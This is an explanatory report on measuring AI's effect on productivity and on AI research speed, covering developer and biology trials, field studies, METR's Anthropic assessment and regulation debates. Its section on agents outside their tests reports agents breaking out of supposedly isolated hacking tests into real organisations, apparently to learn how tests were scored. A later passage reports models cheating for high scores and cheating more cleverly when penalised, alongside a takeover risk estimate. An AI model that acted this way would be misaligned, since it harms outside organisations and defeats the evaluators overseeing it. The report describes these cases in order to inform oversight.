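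The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't prove that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. As in METR's first trial, the forecasters expected much more help from AI than the researchers observed.

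The partial results look better for AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 might have more than doubled a novice's chances but probably did not triple them.

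Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping. These novices had four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might benefit more. The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone.

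An official planning a testing laboratory would have her staff run studies roughly like this one. Its 39 four-hour sessions were not enough to establish whether AI had helped. She would need many more participants, or easier intermediate goals chosen in advance.

### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies can follow many more people for longer than randomized experiments can, but they lack random assignment. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the main code.

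*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Because everyone's output was changing over that period, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Its main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

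Even that figure is uncertain. Different statistical methods put the average gain since adoption between 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use, which could explain why short trials find so little effect. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. METR's developers had been working on projects that were ten years old on average.

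In the study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the added burden fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but hard-to-maintain code can take years to cause trouble. Spending per pull request on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose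 more than tenfold.

The company had set no limit on that spending and was already keen on AI. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether writing more code leads to more software being finished, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately.

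They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
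| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase that people often quote is in commits, while releases rose by only 30%. The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 11%. Since less active developers had larger gains, total commits probably rose by less than 180%.

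Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort, such as testing or review. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and the effort stays fixed, this stage's output is multiplied by

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the output of the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of effort. Substitution is impossible when σ is 0 and easy when it is above 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten, or even by a million, raises it by only about 26%, because the reviewers have no time to look at the extra code.

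This ceiling holds only while people do the later work. If AI could review code as well as people do, reviewers would no longer limit output, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already moved partway toward this. The 30% rise in releases is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect once it can handle the later stages. An official who treated it as a lasting limit could be proved wrong by a change in one stage.

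Releasing more software creates value only if people want it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces. The number of new apps rose quickly on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

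AI's value to the wider economy also depends on how many firms use it. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it quadruples in the same eight months. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect adoption to lag behind capability in this way for decades. The share of firms using AI doesn't show how much work it does in each one, though, and a few heavy users could matter more than thousands of firms with only a chatbot subscription.

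### What agents did outside their tests

The studies so far measure how much AI helps people with work they have chosen, but in 2026 agents also did some things that nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April.

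Experiments on usefulness would not have produced this evidence, because researchers decide in advance what to measure, usually time or success. An agent that finished its task quickly after breaking into someone else's computer would count as a good result. The experiments are also too small to catch rare behaviour. METR's first trial included 136 tasks on which developers could use AI. If an agent did something dangerous once in every thousand tasks, a trial of that size would have an 87% chance of missing it. A company that ran 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 100 cases a day.

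The incidents show that the agents could break out and sometimes did, but nobody can work out how often this happens without knowing how many comparable tests ended without a breakout. They also happened during tests of hacking, and an agent updating a spreadsheet may be much less likely to attack anyone. Still, the official can learn from them that her laboratory will have to contain the systems it tests, and that she can't assume a setting marked "isolated" will do that.

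### How old the evidence is when it arrives

Every one of these studies describes AI at a particular time, and readers see the results later:

| Study | Period studied | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer trial | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month after it ended |
| Biology trial | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months after it ended |
| Second developer trial | from August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months after it began |
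| Study of one company | January 2024–April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 months after the data ended |
| GitHub study | 2022–March 2026 | May 2026 | 2 months after the activity data ended |

One month was long enough for the models to go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before METR had finished its first trial, in which most developers were still using older versions. By the time Hong and colleagues published, both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had come out. With a doubling time of four months, the best model's time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 during a six-month delay. The gap can keep growing after publication, since people may go on citing a striking result for years.

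Some findings should stay useful longer than the exact figures. Developers can feel faster while working more slowly, and because this is a fact about people, it gives planners a lasting reason to distrust self-reports, including flattering ones from staff at AI companies. Repeated measurements also show trends. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 140% when developers added agents that worked alongside them, and to 180% with agents that worked alone. An official could learn more by repeating a modest study every six months than by running one large trial.

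However, repeating a study gets harder as people come to depend on AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, which might persuade more developers to work without AI for a while. It could also return to tasks set by researchers, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks AI does best but would be less like their ordinary work. A third option is to have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, but developers who refuse to do half their work without AI are unlikely to agree to do all of it without AI.

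## How fast AI is speeding up AI research inside the laboratories

The developers in METR's trials worked on software that other people use. Programmers at an AI company work on AI itself, so if AI makes them faster, the next model arrives sooner and may make them faster again. Researchers can try to measure this speed-up in present systems, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on its size. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant called it the most important component of the *AI 2027* forecast. People who plan from present systems and people who plan from trajectories both need an estimate of it, but they disagree about the number.

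If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed there, a milestone four years away would arrive in two. This would not be an explosion, because the pace would not keep growing. By the time the official's three-year laboratory project finished, AI would have made six years' worth of progress at the old pace. That would hurt her plans, but she could still extrapolate future progress. To tell a steady speed-up from a growing one, she would need at least two measurements of the speed-up, taken some time apart.

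### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders depended mostly on what the companies chose to tell them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic then let METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, but did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves. METR published its assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

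Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The evidence available to outsiders is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. This calculation includes models that Anthropic never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October.

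Newer, unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Someone looking only at public models could still say so, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, had favoured the single-jump view in May. He suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have increased its training compute by an amount it could not repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which rules out Todd's second explanation. The first is still possible.

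The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Over that range, the official's three years of building would span 3.3 to 8.7 years of progress at the old rate.

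The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimate is also a ratio of the new rate of progress to the old one, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal rate for that period would have been 20% higher, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6. In the other direction, METR lists evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that AECI has at times understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

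### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even a firm figure for the acceleration would not show how much of it AI had caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, its progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which agrees with the speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred when it moved its dates forward in November.

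Both inputs to that sum are uncertain. The table shows how many times as fast AI would be making Anthropic's progress under different assumptions about each:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 |

These figures are slightly too low because they are calculated as if Anthropic's staff had no AI help in the earlier period, when they already had some. Still, the lower figures would have surprised almost nobody. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expects AI to transform research fairly soon, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

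The 80% is the least certain number in the assessment. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI, but it is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and on chips for experiments.

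METR gives a plausible account of how AI helps. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. Most of the speed-up comes from this kind of assistance. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

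Trying more ideas requires more chips, so a shortage of chips could in theory halt the speed-up. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It does not have much confidence in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the detail behind the conclusion, among other things.

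### Twelve times as productive

In October, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

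Suppose the staff are right. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 12 and p = 55%, the overall speedup is 2.0. AI could therefore make people 12 times as fast at slightly more than half of their work, and the company would only double its pace. Nobody has measured the 55%, which is the fraction that makes the two reports consistent. Making AI infinitely fast at that fraction would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2, while extending the twelvefold gain to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.7. A planner should therefore worry less about the next increase in the staff's multiplier than about how much of the work is still limited by people or chips.

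People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd cited Greenblatt's estimate that their labour productivity had really risen to about 1.6 times its previous level. Because research also needs chips, Todd thought this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a real fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

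Todd's two figures allow a rough check on METR's estimate. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, Todd's figures of 1.6 for productivity and 1.2 for progress imply a power of about 0.39. A real fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain 2.6 times as fast. METR's estimate would therefore require Anthropic's staff to be about four times as productive as they would be without AI, which is a third of what they reported but still a very large change.

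The growth in the self-reports may be more informative than their level. Anthropic's researchers gave a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. The October figure was double what staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If people exaggerated by the same factor each time, AI's real effect would have grown sixfold since February. That estimate is probably too high, since the polls differed and the staff who use AI most may be the most likely to answer.

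Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but code is an imperfect measure of research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, argued that this implies a surprisingly large effect on research. Kwa (2026) accepts that eight times the code is not eight times the research, but finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's result depends on each line being as good and as concise as before, and the GitHub study, in which lines of code rose 17-fold but releases rose only 30%, gives little support for that assumption.

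Workers seem to distinguish speed from value. In a survey by METR (2026), they reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its reliance on a staff survey, objecting to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. The review also said the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

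### What AI does on real research tasks

Naam thinks benchmarks and opinions are both the wrong evidence for how fast AI is speeding up AI research. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often AI completed research tasks of different lengths inside the company. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read these figures as flat. Google then published similar figures for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

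From these data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from capability scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

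Part of the gap depends on whose working time is measured, since newcomers of the kind METR times took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on the same problems. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own researchers would take, adjusting for this difference reduces the gap to between twofold and eightfold. Naam acknowledges the difference but puts it at tenfold at most, and regards the rest of the gap as a real failure of the benchmarks.

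Naam's argument about growth is more serious. A constant eightfold gap would only delay the forecasts by a year, because it equals three doublings at four months each. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If he is right, the gap is widening and benchmark scores are becoming a worse guide to research.

How researchers choose tasks may explain some of this. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder and vaguer work, so the success rate on hour-long tasks could stay flat even as the agents got better. METR's second developer trial had the reverse problem because developers held back the tasks that AI did best. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

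Naam's data and METR's assessment also measure different things, at different companies. An agent that can be left alone for only 16 minutes may still save a researcher most of a day if she checks its work and asks for corrections several times. METR found that Anthropic's gains came mainly from this kind of supervised use. The OpenAI and Google figures are therefore strong evidence that AI cannot yet run research by itself, but much weaker evidence against a speed-up of 1.7. They also give a reason to distrust the benchmark half of METR's case, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI does best.

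Some people with short timelines already expect a large gap between the two kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. The coding results led him to raise this estimate from about 15%.

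Researchers could check this by giving agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to judge the results. To pass, the agents would have to choose what to try and recognise a result worth keeping, as well as do good engineering.

Anthropic also keeps an index of how far AI has automated the company's research. Zvi reports that Todd extended the index's trend and projected that Claude would lead this research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. The trend may not continue at the same pace, because AI presumably takes over the tasks that are easiest to hand over first.

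The work that isn't automated limits how much automation can speed up research. If Claude took over half of the research, measured in working time, and did it instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go at most twice as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from help with the work that people still led.

OpenAI describes its progress by milestones instead. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Human direction makes the claim easier to reconcile with Naam's 16 minutes. Employers expect to correct an intern, but a task that needed correction could count as a failure in a test of unaided work.

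OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028. Its definition of an intern doesn't include choosing what to study, so meeting the intern goal is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the researcher goal on time.

### The dispute over the redactions

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that information, which they did. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw everything might not have reached the same conclusions.

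Naam calls Anthropic's conduct irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. OpenAI, by contrast, published enough for him to make his own calculations. He wants the companies to compete over how much they disclose.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was assessing. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision and says the company is still considering the matter.

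The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold a training method, or even the news that one part of training has suddenly become much more efficient, since a competitor would know where to look. It is much less convincing for headcount, or for a single number that summarises how fast algorithms are improving. Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, so its competitors knew there was something to copy.

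An episode from August shows how a laboratory's public statement can be consistent with its private estimate without revealing how high that estimate is. Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

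METR's own position is also somewhat awkward. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is reassuring about its honesty, but it is poorly placed to make demands of Anthropic because it depends on the company's invitation.

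Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but still thinks the report was worth having. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would partly address McCandlish's objection, since legislators can read sensitive evidence without publishing it.

### Which disclosures would settle it

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. The value of that analysis will depend more on whether outsiders can recalculate its headline number than on the number itself.

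Settling how much Anthropic has accelerated would require the benchmark results behind AECI for every model, released or not, and the date each became available to staff. Other researchers could then vary the choice of models and the assumptions about difficulty, and try to find out why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Sharing this data would not reveal how Anthropic trained its models.

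AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. With monthly figures for research staff, experiment compute and training compute, economists could subtract the part of the acceleration that those inputs explain, as Imas and Garicano have tried to do from outside. A company could also give its next internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month early, then compare how many useful results each half produced. Researchers might dislike the wait, but they would still have the previous model, so fewer would refuse to take part than in METR's trials.

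Assessing Naam's side of the dispute requires common definitions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each report success by task length every month, state whose working time they use to measure that length, and separate tasks that AI finished alone from those that needed a person's help. Each company could also test every new model on the same private set of past research tasks. This would show whether a flat success rate meant that AI had stopped improving or that people had started giving it harder tasks.

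A second METR assessment in spring 2027, with the same methods and access, would be the most useful disclosure for the official. If AI were still making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, she could plan for rapid but fairly steady improvement. If the figure had reached 3 while staff and chips grew at their usual rate, she would have direct evidence that the feedback loop was strengthening, and little reason to wait for a third assessment.

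## Arguments for and against acting on forecasts before the evidence is in

If the official waits for a second METR assessment, she will know more in spring 2027 than she does now, but she will have several months less to build anything. Her advisers disagree about whether she should wait. Some think new technology changes society slowly enough for governments to respond to harms as they appear, and that rules for systems nobody has seen usually do damage. Others think that by the time anyone can prove a measure is necessary, it will be too late to carry it out.

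### Slow adoption

The best-known case for the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI's effects will take decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Those effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

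The evidence that AI spreads slowly comes partly from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution explains much of the delay. Epic, a medical-software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made the tool look better in testing because it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Adoption is slow in ordinary offices too, where generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, according to research cited in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). If AI does harm mainly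 through use, and use spreads this slowly, regulators have time to respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, they introduced automatic halts to trading.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. An intelligence explosion would require even less adoption, because only AI companies would need to use their own newest models, which they already do.

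Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain that slow adoption is an argument about jobs and the economy. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. Planners therefore can't rely on slow adoption to give them time to address misuse. The original essay also located AI's risks mainly in deployment, but OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

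Their position on the wider economy has hardly changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. A gradual start fits decades of slow change and the early part of an exponential curve equally well.

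Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads, predicted that AI could take over every task people can specify without causing a sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. But he thinks people could lose control if AI improved itself in a closed loop, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power. The AI Futures Project is planning for the same loop. He and the project now disagree more about whether the loop is close than about whether it would be dangerous.

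### The cost of acting too early

The case against early rules holds even if adoption is fast. Kapoor and Narayanan cite American officials' attempts to restrict earlier digital technologies. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid the encryption rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials who wanted restrictions were right that criminals would use encryption, but they badly underestimated how useful it would be to everyone else.

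Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. A compliance bill of $5 million is 5% of a $100 million budget but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. Licensing would leave fewer developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products depend on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also worry that lawmakers will set legal categories too soon. For example, a law might label all AI in hiring as high-risk, although some of it chooses between candidates and some only reads scanned forms.

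Restrictions on AI can also block remedies for the dangers they are meant to prevent. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives the example of AI that could design a deadly virus but could also help design a vaccine against it.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer these objections by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. They think the opposite about process rules, because labels, registers and incident reports give governments evidence. A registration rule that covers the wrong company also does little harm, since the company just fills in some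 unnecessary forms.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. One would give the authorities unredacted documents and the public a redacted version, which would have settled much of the dispute over METR's report on Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. The historical cases mostly count against early bans and are weak evidence against early reporting rules.

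Critics also fear that reporting requirements will gradually lead to control. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers to pass them. This reply is fair but incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of strong intervention to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would ban models that anyone can download or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

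Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks, whether or not AI was involved. They would pay experts to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They estimate that restrictions on leading models can delay the wide availability of similar abilities by at most a few months. If so, a government cannot wait for a dangerous model to appear before it starts, because securing thousands of buildings and networks will take much longer than that. Resilience therefore has to begin before the evidence is complete, although it requires less precise forecasts than a ban does.

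### Testing ideas on real models

Another reason for safety researchers to stay close to present systems is that they need something to experiment on. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano considered the possibility that people would build AGI with techniques much like existing ones. He called this "prosaic" AGI because it would require no fundamental discovery about intelligence. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. If AGI is going to be prosaic, researchers can test alignment methods on existing systems, find out which ones fail, and scale up the rest. Researchers who work only from theory can't check their ideas this way, and may spend years on problems with a kind of system that is never built.

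This approach has served researchers well. Today's systems did come from scaling up machine learning, and experiments have exposed problems that theory alone could hardly have described in such detail. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A researcher in 2016 could have guessed this but had no model to measure it on.

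In 2026, Christiano concluded that people should probably slow AI development now, because none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He bases this on what present systems do and where he thinks they are heading. His 2016 proposal also relied on a forecast of how AI would develop, because experiments on existing models are useful for AGI safety only if AGI resembles those models.

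The experiments may stop being a good guide once models pass human intelligence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, describes this change as a "phase shift" in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a podcast interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. People can usually tell whether a less capable model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but past human level, models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. An alignment method could therefore pass every test that people can mark and still fail on work they cannot judge. Irving thinks the companies' plans might still work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

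### When more is different

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made the more general point that having more of something can change how it behaves. Enough uranium packed closely together, for example, starts a chain reaction that a small amount would not. Steinhardt argued that similar changes occur in machine learning. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that and smaller models were much worse at it. Someone who studied only the smaller models would have had little reason to plan for this ability.

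Some of these jumps depend on how people measure them. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the attacker must get all ten right. An AI that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. An evaluator who recorded only finished attacks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump. Scoring each step would show steady improvement and give some warning, although victims would still face a sudden rise in completed attacks. The official's laboratory should therefore score the steps as well as the outcome.

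Steinhardt's argument also poses a problem for people who plan from the trajectory, because if nobody can predict how larger systems will behave from smaller ones, nobody can design detailed safeguards for them in advance. Steinhardt thinks experimental findings often carry over to new systems further than people expect, and he wants researchers to use thought experiments alongside them. His argument supports looking for surprises rather than writing a long rule about any particular one.

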